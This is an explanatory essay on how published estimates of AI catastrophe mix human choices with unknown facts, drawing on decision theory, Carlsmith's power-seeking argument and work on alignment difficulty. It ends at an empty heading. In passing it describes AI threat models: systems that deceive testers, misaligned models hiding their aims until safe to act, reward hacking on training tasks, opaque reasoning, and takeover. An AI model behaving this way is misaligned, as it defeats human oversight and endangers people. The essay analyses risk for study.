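# Human Choices and Unknown Facts in Estimates of AI Catastrophe

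## What does a probability of AI catastrophe assume about human behaviour?

A catastrophe estimate is the probability someone gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a specified, very large harm by a specified date. People in the field usually call this "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) treats the reaction to that post as a sign that the term had gone mainstream. The estimates collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered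 neural networks, gives 10% to 20% but adds that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Estimates differ partly because people define the event differently. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers specifies that his probability covers only extinction by AI. Estimates also depend on the time period they cover. Harford cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who asks that every forecast have an objective measure and a deadline. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Their forecasts put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

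Even when the event and the date are specified, the probability of catastrophe depends on what people do in the meantime. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who left mathematical research to work on AI safety, thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety, at least in the short term, than better mathematical theory. Anyone who agrees with him has at least two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the treaty and a higher one without it. A single published figure could be either of them or a mixture.

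A few terms help to keep these apart. A choice is a factor that some identified person or body can set by deciding, such as whether a legislature passes a licensing law or whether a company delays a release. A state of nature is a fact that affects the outcome, is unknown to the decision-maker and is not set by the decision at hand. The usual example is alignment difficulty: how much time, effort and insight it takes to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. (Plenty of real factors are awkward to sort, since one body's choice is another body's guess.)

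A condition is something an estimate assumes to be true, stated after "if" or "given". It can be a choice, as in "given a treaty", or a state of nature, as in "given that alignment is hard". A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given a stated condition, such as a policy being followed. An all-things-considered estimate is the probability of catastrophe averaged over everything uncertain, including what people will choose.

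### How conditional estimates add up to one figure

A rule called the law of total probability connects the two sorts of estimate. Divide the future into cases that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. For each case, multiply the probability of catastrophe in that case by the probability that the case comes about. Then add up the results. With C for catastrophe and B₁ to Bₙ for the cases, and with the upright bar read as "given":

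P(C) = P(C | B₁) × P(B₁) + P(C | B₂) × P(B₂) + … + P(C | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ)

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy and a 40% chance that it is hard. Developers will either go slowly or race one another. The forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe in each combination as follows.

| | Developers go slowly | Developers race |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy (60%) | 1% | 5% |
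| Alignment is hard (40%) | 20% | 60% |
| Averaged over difficulty | 8.6% | 27% |

The bottom row comes from applying the law within each column:

P(C | slow) = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.086

P(C | race) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.27

These are conditional estimates. To get an all-things-considered figure the forecaster must also predict the developers. Suppose the chance that they go slowly is 25%:

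P(C) = 0.25 × 0.086 + 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.224

So the forecaster's p(doom) is 22.4%. The calculation uses the same 60/40 split in both columns, which is right only if the developers' pace is unrelated to how hard alignment is. If developers slowed down because their tests had alarmed them, the split would have to differ between the columns.

Averaging over the developers' behaviour instead gives 4% if alignment is easy and 50% if it is hard. One set of beliefs has now produced nine probabilities of the same event, and the forecaster could honestly report any of them, depending on the question asked. A government that can impose a slow pace needs the 8.6% and 27% figures, because doing so would lower the probability by the difference, 18.4 percentage points. Someone who has no influence over developers and only wants to know how worried to be needs the 22.4% figure.

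The single figure also hides where people disagree. A second forecaster might accept every number in the table but think developers are 90% likely to go slowly. That forecaster's overall estimate would be 10.4%, less than half of the first one's, though they disagree only about what developers will do. A third could believe the risk is 22.4% however fast developers move. The first and third forecasters would report the same p(doom), but the first would have a strong safety reason to want a slowdown and the third would have none.

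Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a tenth of a percentage point multiplied by the world's population, so the result is the same whether the risk falls from 22.4% to 22.3% or from 1% to 0.9%. The mathematicians need to know how much their work changes the probability, and an all-things-considered figure does not contain that information.

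### What published estimates suppose people will do

The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum commentary from the same year, quotes his definition of such a catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

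He wrote that his numbers "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and he called them his best guesses with humanity's responses taken into account. He had considered the common alternative of assuming business as usual, under which concern and resources stay where they are today. That assumption would have made his estimates "substantially higher", and he thought the higher figures would mislead by overstating the chance that the catastrophe happens. Quoting his one in ten as the danger if nobody acts therefore understates that danger.

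Ord put the total existential risk from all sources at one in six. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber gun, one of which he expected people to remove in time. Two bullets would make the risk one in three, so he was counting on human effort to halve it. Because the comparison covers all the risks together, it is hard to say how much too low his figure for AI alone would be without that effort, and doubling it would be guesswork.

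Other forecasters leave out the expected effort. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", that is, by pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) reports that the figure holds even without additional intervention from current longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. Many of them worked on AI safety.

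The remaining 10% still assumes that people work to make AI safe. Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would develop gradually and that researchers would properly fix the safety problems they met along the way. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His condition excludes only the efforts of longtermists, a small group, so the estimate still depends on his prediction of how everyone else will respond. In a later forum exchange, where he compared himself with Ord, Shah supposed that longtermists might halve the risk, which would bring his all-things-considered estimate to 5%, a number he called "very made up". He also said there that Ord prefers not to condition on anything because it is usually unclear what exactly one is conditioning on.

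Both men's figures are now old. Shah went on to lead Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify significant effort, but said no argument he had seen made him expect it by default.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a different assumption. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), he describes a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no highly surprising insights. He argues that even then there is a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover, a word he had used in an earlier essay to mean more than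 about 10%. This is only a lower bound on the chance of success, so the risk could be anything up to about 90%. He expects four kinds of work to improve those odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are successful but careful, and information security.

Shah and Karnofsky described different baselines. A baseline is the course of action assumed when no new measure is taken, and news reports can make it easy to miss. Scribner's article includes a chart of experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, the highest of which is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. According to the chart's label, the estimates apply "under the current business path", and a reader who skips those words will mistake a conditional estimate for an unconditional prediction.

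A forecaster can also make the estimate conditional on a plan, meaning a described set of choices. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a separate figure for the risk of AI takeover under each plan.

### The dispute over "p(doom)"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction by AI for longer than almost anyone, dislikes p(doom), though many people assume he invented it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a forum post, reproduces a thread in which he gives his reasons. His first is that "you want action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given that people take some particular action. His second is that people with the same number may have very different models of how things work, as the first and third forecasters above do. He adds that most people lack the training in calibration to state such a number meaningfully, and that in practice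 people use it to signal identity, like an astrological sign.

Harford raises a similar doubt by retelling a story about strategic planners at a large mainframe maker, who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but it did not distinguish between power in mainframes, which the company sold, and power in laptops and game consoles.

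The forum post proposes keeping p(doom) but splitting it into two figures. One would give the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The other would give the risk all things considered. The split separates how hard the problem is from how competently humanity will handle it. One reply objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could greatly overstate the real danger, and that listeners will keep mistaking it for a forecast of what will happen. The objection is fair, and it applies to any conditional estimate whose condition the forecaster does not expect to hold. Such a number is still useful for comparing views on the technical problem, as long as the condition is stated with it.

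The replies also object that the event is poorly defined. One says people use "doom" to mean several things: AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by AI takeover, or the loss of all value in the future. It adds that these would probably have quite different probabilities. Even careful estimates have this problem. The commentary on Ord's estimates leaves open whether his one in ten covers only AI systems that disregard their operators' wishes, or also obedient systems that make catastrophic mistakes, systems that serve a malicious person, and systems that upset the nuclear balance as a side effect.

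Shah's 90% estimate is ambiguous about both what outcome it covers and whose intervention it excludes. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* identified three wordings of the claim. The interviewer had asked how likely it was that things go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". One summary turned this into the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. Another made it the chance that, without additional intervention by longtermists, adversarial AI will not cause extinction. "Things go well" is a much broader claim than "no extinction by adversarial AI", and a world without additional safety research differs from one without additional intervention by longtermists. Shah later chose the narrowest wording as the best. He also said that on another day, or with slightly different words in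 the question, he might have answered 80% or 95%.

Yudkowsky would replace p(doom) with the question of what minimum policy would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One participant in the discussion asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, a rule made by American regulators and a change of heart at the top AI companies are very different things. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and could not tell whether "prevent" meant reducing it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The policy question therefore still requires a probability, and that probability has to be estimated for a named actor taking a stated course of action.

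One reply comes close to the table in the invented example. Its writer says the valuable numbers are mostly probabilities of some bad outcome given both the hidden facts about misalignment and the strategy that people adopt against it. The discussion also includes a defence of simply asking, "What's your P(AI takeover)?" On this view, the question is reasonable and it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line figure, even though that figure depends on the variables that matter for decisions.

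## Which factors are choices, and whose choices are they?

A forecaster who gives a probability of catastrophe for each combination of hidden facts and human strategy must first decide which factors are facts and which are strategy. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, has a standard way to separate them. Leonard Savage illustrates it with an omelette in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has three options for a sixth, still unbroken, which may be rotten.

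| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and the cells are outcomes. The cook chooses the row but not the column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes Savage's states as the features of the world that the agent doesn't control and is uncertain about.

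To compare acts, Savage multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and adds up the results:

EU(A) = u(A, S₁) × P(S₁) + u(A, S₂) × P(S₂) + … + u(A, Sₙ) × P(Sₙ)

Here A is an act, S₁ to Sₙ are the states, u is a number for how good each outcome is, and EU is the act's expected utility. If the only thing that matters is whether a catastrophe happens, a sum of the same form gives the probability of catastrophe under each act. The 8.6% and 27% in the earlier invented example are sums of this kind, with the developers' pace as the act and alignment difficulty as the state. (Savage's agent has probabilities for the states but none for her own acts, a gap that *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats as a failing and that matters when a developer forecasts its own decisions.)

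Sometimes a decision-maker does not know what an act would lead to, even in a given state. For example, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage splits the two states into four, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. A legislature that does not know whether a licensing law would work can do the same. Passing the law is its act, and whether such laws work is part of the state, as is alignment difficulty.

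One decision can lead to others, and Savage treats the whole chain as a single act. In his omelet example, one act is "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A developer's plan to release a model if it passes certain tests, and otherwise wait, is also one act. Savage conceded that nobody can plan a whole life this way, or even a picnic. He recommended applying the method to small, artificially limited problems, but could offer no general rules for choosing them. Which factors count as choices therefore depends partly on how much of the world the forecaster decides to include.

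### When a state depends on the act

Savage's sum uses the same P(S) for every act. That is legitimate only if the act makes no difference to which state comes about, and forgetting this leads to absurd advice. Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, examines an argument that the philosopher Michael Dummett had set in wartime Britain during an air raid:

1. Either I will be killed in this raid or I will not.
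2. Suppose I will be killed. Then I will be killed even if I take precautions, so precautions are ineffective.
3. Suppose I will not be killed. Then I will survive even if I take no precautions, so precautions are unnecessary.
4. Either way, precautions are pointless.

The argument is no better or worse when applied to AI. Either AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 or it will not. If it will, safety research will fail, and if it will not, the research is unnecessary.

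Dummett traced the argument's mistake to the word "if". Any meaning weak enough to allow the step from "I will be killed" to "if I take precautions, I will be killed" is too weak to show that precautions are ineffective. Stalnaker roughly agreed, but wanted to explain why the argument is tempting. On his account, steps 2 and 3 are each reasonable for a person who has grounds to accept the supposition. Someone who knew he would be killed, but hadn't yet decided whether to take precautions, could reasonably call them pointless. The mistake, on this account, is in step 4, which applies those conclusions to someone who lacks that knowledge.

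In Savage's table, the mistake is to use "killed" and "not killed" as the columns. The philosopher Titelbaum gives a numerical example of this mistake in a textbook chapter on decision theory. A student values passing an exam at 18 if he studied and 20 if he did not, and failing at −5 if he studied and −3 if he did not. Not studying is two points better in both columns, so he decides not to study. He has ignored that studying affects whether he passes. Savage knew of this limitation and required acts and states to be independent.

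The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped that requirement. In his version the probability of each state may vary with the act:

EU(A) = u(A, S₁) × P(S₁ | A) + … + u(A, Sₙ) × P(Sₙ | A)

Titelbaum works through Jeffrey's example of a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will make the same choice. Each cell below gives the value of the outcome and, in brackets, the probability that a believer in deterrence would assign to it.

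| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 (10%) | 0 (90%) |
| Disarm | −50 (80%) | 50 (20%) |

Disarming is 50 points better in both columns. With Savage's sum it therefore wins by 50, whatever single probability of war one puts in. Jeffrey's formula reverses the result:

EU(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

EU(disarm) = 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

Deterrence may or may not work as its believers suppose, but their belief now affects the answer, as it should.

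A forecaster who finds that a factor depends on the act therefore has two remedies. Savage's is to look for a deeper fact that the act doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker considering quitting. Her lifespan is a poor choice of state, because smoking shortens it, but her body's propensity to react to smoking is a suitable one. Joyce (2009) calls the general form of such states "dependency hypotheses". Each specifies as fully as possible how the things an agent cares about might depend on what she does. For an AI developer choosing how much to spend on safety, "an extra year of work would be enough to make the model safe" is a better state than "the model passes its safety tests", which the spending can affect.

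Jeffrey keeps the awkward factor and gives it a separate probability under each act. This suits factors like public opinion, where nobody can name the deeper facts. But P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A, can be high when the act is merely a sign of the state and doesn't help cause it. Causal decision theory instead uses a probability that reflects only the act's effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry. The difference matters a good deal when people judge a policy by the risk in places that adopted it.

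### Two ways to lay out a decision

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of their original paper, presents it as usable by computers and easily understood by people of any technical background. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) dates its invention to the mid-1970s and describes it as a replacement for awkward work with decision trees. Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain facts or events, and a diamond for how good or bad the result is. An arrow into an oval means its probabilities depend on whatever the arrow comes from. An arrow into a rectangle marks something the decision-maker will know when deciding.

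A developer considering whether to delay a release would draw that decision as a rectangle, and alignment difficulty, test results and rivals' conduct as ovals. One arrow runs from alignment difficulty to test results, because bad results are more likely if the problem is hard. Another runs from test results to the decision. If rivals would respond to a delay, an arrow also runs from the decision to their conduct. No arrow runs from the decision to alignment difficulty, because a delay gives researchers more time but doesn't change how much time they need.

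When a legislature draws the same situation, the technology is the same, but the rectangle is now its licensing law. The developer's delay becomes an oval, with an arrow from the law to the delay.

A table can do the same job. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, sort the parts of a long-term policy problem under four letters, XLRM:

- X, exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision-makers' control that may affect whether their strategies succeed.
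- L, policy levers: the near-term actions that make up those strategies.
- R, relationships: how the factors affect one another, and so how the future may unfold.
- M, measures: the standards by which decision-makers and others rank the results.

For a legislature worried about AI, licensing and liability rules would be policy levers (L), and alignment difficulty would be an uncertainty outside its control (X). How a delay affects the amount of safety work would be a relationship (R). The probability of catastrophe by 2050 would be a measure of outcomes (M), perhaps alongside economic growth.

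Lempert and colleagues applied the scheme to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Their entries under X include the cost and effectiveness of policy interventions. Decision-makers control whether they intervene but are uncertain what the intervention will do. X also includes "future decisionmakers", with their information, values and capabilities. A law passed in 2060 will be somebody's choice, but it is an uncertainty for anyone deciding today. Present governments can try to narrow the options of later ones, which is part of the method's purpose, but they cannot decide for them.

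The study was not written for a particular decision-maker, so it asked readers to imagine a United Nations environmental summit using the analysis. Without some such audience, the study could not have distinguished levers, the factors a decision-maker can choose, from uncertainties. Most published catastrophe estimates don't name an audience.

### Control depends on who is deciding

The table below classifies seven factors by how much control each of four readers has over them. "Sets" means the factor is a choice for that reader. "Influences" means the reader cannot determine the factor but can change its probabilities, so it needs Jeffrey's treatment. "Takes as given" means the reader's decisions hardly affect it. The entries are rough judgements, and a very large country or company would have more control than the table shows.

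| Factor | A legislature | One developer | A group of governments | A private citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets, at home | Influences, by lobbying | Sets, among its members | Takes as given |
| A company's safety spending | Influences, by requiring a minimum | Sets its own | Influences, through common rules | Takes as given |
| Rivals' conduct | Influences at home, less so abroad | Influences, if they respond to it | Influences, across borders | Takes as given |
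| Computing costs | Influences, through taxes and export rules | Influences slightly | Influences | Takes as given |
| Alignment difficulty | Takes as given | Takes as given | Takes as given | Takes as given |
| Public reaction | Influences | Influences | Influences | Sets only his or her own |
| Behaviour of AI systems | Influences, through rules on testing | Influences, through training | Influences, through common rules | Takes as given |

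Only alignment difficulty has the same entry for everyone, and even that supposes it is a fixed fact, which some people dispute.

No reader, including a developer, sets how AI systems behave. A developer chooses the training method, the tests and the release date, but if it could also choose how the system behaves in every situation, it would have solved the alignment problem. So "given that we test the model for six months before release" is a condition about a choice, while "given that our model behaves as intended" is a condition about a state of nature, which nobody can make true just by adopting it as policy.

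A group of governments can control factors that no member controls alone. Each country is uncertain what laws the others will have, but a treaty binding them all would make those laws a joint choice. This may be why Tsimerman expects so much from a treaty. But the group counts as a single decision-maker only if its members keep their agreements. A government that is unsure whether it will sign, or whether the others will cheat, should still treat the treaty as uncertain.

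The earlier invented figures can be reworked for each reader. A government able to impose a slow pace on the whole industry would cut the probability of catastrophe from 22.4%, the figure for an industry left alone, to 8.6%. That is a fall of 13.8 percentage points, less than the 18.4 that separate a slow pace from a certain race, because developers might have gone slowly anyway. One developer can slow down only itself. Suppose that by doing so it would raise the chance of a slow pace across the industry from 25% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would then be:

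0.35 × 0.086 + 0.65 × 0.27 = 0.206

That is 1.8 points below the original 22.4%, or about 13% of the reduction the government could achieve. A private citizen can barely change the 22.4%. All three readers hold the same beliefs about the technology and about how the industry behaves if left alone.

How a factor is classified also changes over time. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that an option can change from a consequence to an act to part of the state of the world. In January, a company's autumn release may be only a likely consequence of the budget its board is approving. In September the release is an act, which the board can still refuse. By December the model is out, and the board has to treat its existence as a fact. Anyone who makes an estimate conditional on the release should state who could still decide on it, and when.

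An estimate causes problems when the person who makes it and the person who reads it control different things. A developer may reasonably state its risk "given our safety budget", because it sets the budget. A legislator doesn't set that budget, so she also needs her own probability that the company will keep to it and an estimate of the risk if it does not.

### Facts and choices in an argument for catastrophe

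Published arguments rarely sort their factors this way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes one of the most careful arguments, using six premises about what will happen by 2070. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and those plans realistically account for what gaining power over people would do for them.

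Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all the premises are true, without assuming that they are independent. The last column of the table sorts the premises by the method above and does not come from Carlsmith.

| Premise, given those before it | Probability | Running product | Fact or choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Mostly fact, but funding and bans matter |
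| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Both |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Mostly fact |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% | Both |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Both |
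| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Mostly a judgement of value |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5% and calls it "highly-unstable". It covers only this kind of catastrophe.

The premise about feasibility depends on choices as well as technical facts, because Carlsmith expects people to become able to build such agents "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". The incentives in premise 2 depend on how useful the systems are, which is a fact, and also on what the law rewards and punishes. A legislature would change these incentives if it made developers pay for all the damage their systems caused.

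Premise 4 requires a system that would seek power and someone who deploys it. The risk factors Carlsmith examines include competition, the number of actors involved and deception by the AI systems, so his single estimate of 65% covers both human decisions and machine behaviour. Premise 5 depends on how capable the systems are and on how people react to early failures, including whether they stop competing for long enough to correct them.

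The 5% is therefore close to an all-things-considered estimate for this type of catastrophe. It includes Carlsmith's predictions about what companies, governments and the public will do, and he says he is not addressing which interventions could lower the risk. To estimate how a law would change the risk, a reader has to estimate the premises again, assuming the law is in force.

A policy that lowers the probability of one premise can raise the probability of a later one. A rule requiring outside tests before deployment, for example, might halve the probability in premise 4 to 32.5%. If nothing else changed, the total would also halve, to about 2.6%. But premise 5 is conditional on premise 4, and the systems that cause great harm despite the tests may be the ones best at deceiving people. If the chance that such harm grows into the disempowerment of humanity rose from 40% to 60%, the total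 would be 3.9%, and the rule would have removed only about a quarter of the risk. These numbers are invented, but any policy that filters out the easier cases can have this effect.

In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total. He might have come to think that alignment is harder, that developers are more reckless, or that powerful systems will arrive sooner, and a policymaker would want to know which. If he had lost confidence in developers, for example, the case for regulating them would be stronger than the case for more technical research.

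### Facts and choices in stories of survival

Carlsmith's argument lists the things that would all have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead examines how humanity could survive. It starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes two ways each could fail.

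The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals (oversight). Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years as failures to survive.

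They picture the four stories as layers of safety, any one of which is enough. To estimate the probability of doom, they suppose that the earlier layers have failed and ask how likely the next is to hold:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed)

With an invented 50% for each of the four, the answer is 6.25%.

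Whether AI hits a technical plateau is a fact about the world, not a choice, and the authors remark that this story requires very little of us. But the plateau must come from a technical barrier that holds however much money and talent people put into overcoming it. If progress stopped because investors lost interest, that would be a choice, and other investors could reverse it. The story also requires that AI never become strong enough for a terrorist group to destroy humanity with it.

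A ban is a choice, but it is hard to say whose. Cappelen and colleagues attribute it to "humanity", which cannot make decisions as a body. They see three obstacles: people would have to agree that AI is an existential threat, many of them would gain by carrying on regardless, and no single participant can stop the race. A legislature can ban the research at home, but it can't be sure the rest of the world will follow. The ban also has to last for thousands of years, so even if every present government signed a treaty, later governments would have to keep renewing it. Those later governments belong with the "future decisionmakers" under X.

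Alignment and oversight each depend on both human choices and unknown facts. The paper traces conflict between AI and people partly to scarce resources and partly to humanity's own plans to control AI, which people could change. On oversight, it argues that increasingly powerful systems need increasingly reliable safeguards. People can choose how hard they try to prevent accidents, but the paper argues that bottlenecks limit how much reliability anyone can achieve.

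The two plateaus can also occur together. Humanity might ban powerful AI without knowing that science would have blocked it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues note that the label given to such a case doesn't affect the overall probability of survival, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to support the ban. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a technical plateau, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if there is neither a plateau nor a ban. A ban that was certain to hold would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percentage points. In the other 30% of cases it would prevent nothing, because powerful AI couldn't have been built anyway.

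That calculation treats the ban as something the reader can impose. A forecaster who can only predict a ban has to estimate its probability, which probably depends on facts about AI. Cappelen and colleagues advise people who put their hopes in a ban to use AI accidents to win support for it. If supporters do this, the chance of a ban depends on how often AI systems fail visibly before they become too powerful to stop, which depends partly on how hard they are to align.

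## Is the difficulty of alignment a fixed fact?

The difficulty of alignment is arguably a state of nature, like whether the sixth egg in Savage's omelet example is rotten. Governments and companies can fund alignment research, but they can't decide how much there is to discover. However, people choose what kind of AI to build, and some kinds may be much easier to align than others, so the difficulty may also depend on human choices.

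Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a developer's early statement of the first view. The company wrote that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible", took no strong stance on where, and divided the range into three scenarios.

| Scenario | What is true of the problem | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Techniques known in 2023 are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption | Speed up good uses of AI and help policymakers with the disruption |
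| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one | Collect the evidence and sound the alarm |

The middle column describes the world and the last column describes choices. Anthropic called the impossibility in the pessimistic scenario "simply an empirical fact".

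In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that the risks depend heavily on what builders and societies choose, and that the right choices can make them very small. This doesn't contradict the 2023 document, because he is discussing risk, which depends on both people's choices and the difficulty of the problem.

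But Amodei's claim that good choices can make the risk very small implies that alignment isn't as hard as it is in the pessimistic scenario. In that scenario, the only choice that would make the risk very small is not to build AI, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He says he believes that people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic can choose its approaches, but not how hard the problems are. Mowshowitz had written a few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that the company looks great if the problems are within the range its approaches can solve, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond it.

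### Difficulty depends on what people build

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of AI development, gave an interview that 80,000 Hours published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Several of his examples suggest that the difficulty of alignment depends partly on developers' choices.

The difficulty of alignment depends partly on how developers build models to reason. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as text, known as a chain of thought. On a long task, this text is the only link between what the model worked out earlier and what it does later, which makes a complicated hidden plan hard to sustain. A future model might instead pass its internal representations, which researchers call neuralese, directly to its later reasoning, and people could not simply read them. Kokotajlo supposes that neuralese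 might be five times more efficient. A developer that kept to readable text would then give up that fivefold gain in exchange for an easier alignment problem.

Another concerns training data. Some of the coding tasks that AI companies train models on have no honest solution, so models can earn a reward only by cheating. Companies look for such tasks and remove them, but Kokotajlo says this isn't their highest priority because they are racing one another. With more time, they could clean the data properly.

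The best-known pessimistic claim about alignment also depends on methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attach two conditions to it that the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, building superintelligence would lead to human extinction if people did it "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

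Developers choose their techniques, but research may or may not give them a better understanding of AI. The claim leaves open how hard alignment would be with different techniques and a much better understanding, so someone could accept it fully and still expect safe superintelligence one day. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can go ahead safely, which they say could take decades.

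In *The Problem*, other MIRI writers (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. They also say that smarter-than-human AI would cause an unprecedented catastrophe if it came this decade. The two statements agree only if methods and understanding don't improve much before 2030.

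Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year. One reason is that a misaligned model might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on seeing each failure and fixing it. Another is that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design.

If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade would probably be too short. He is more hopeful about a decade in which humans first produce honest AI researchers as good as themselves, because a billion of these, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could plausibly finish the research in a few years. He thinks people will probably reach that point with enough time left if the world carries out his group's proposed slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, really well, but all things considered, he thinks they won't.

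Kokotajlo reports that people at MIRI expect his sequence to break down at an earlier stage, when human decision-makers approve designs that only seem aligned. This prediction is partly about alignment and partly about the decision-makers.

### Work needed and work done

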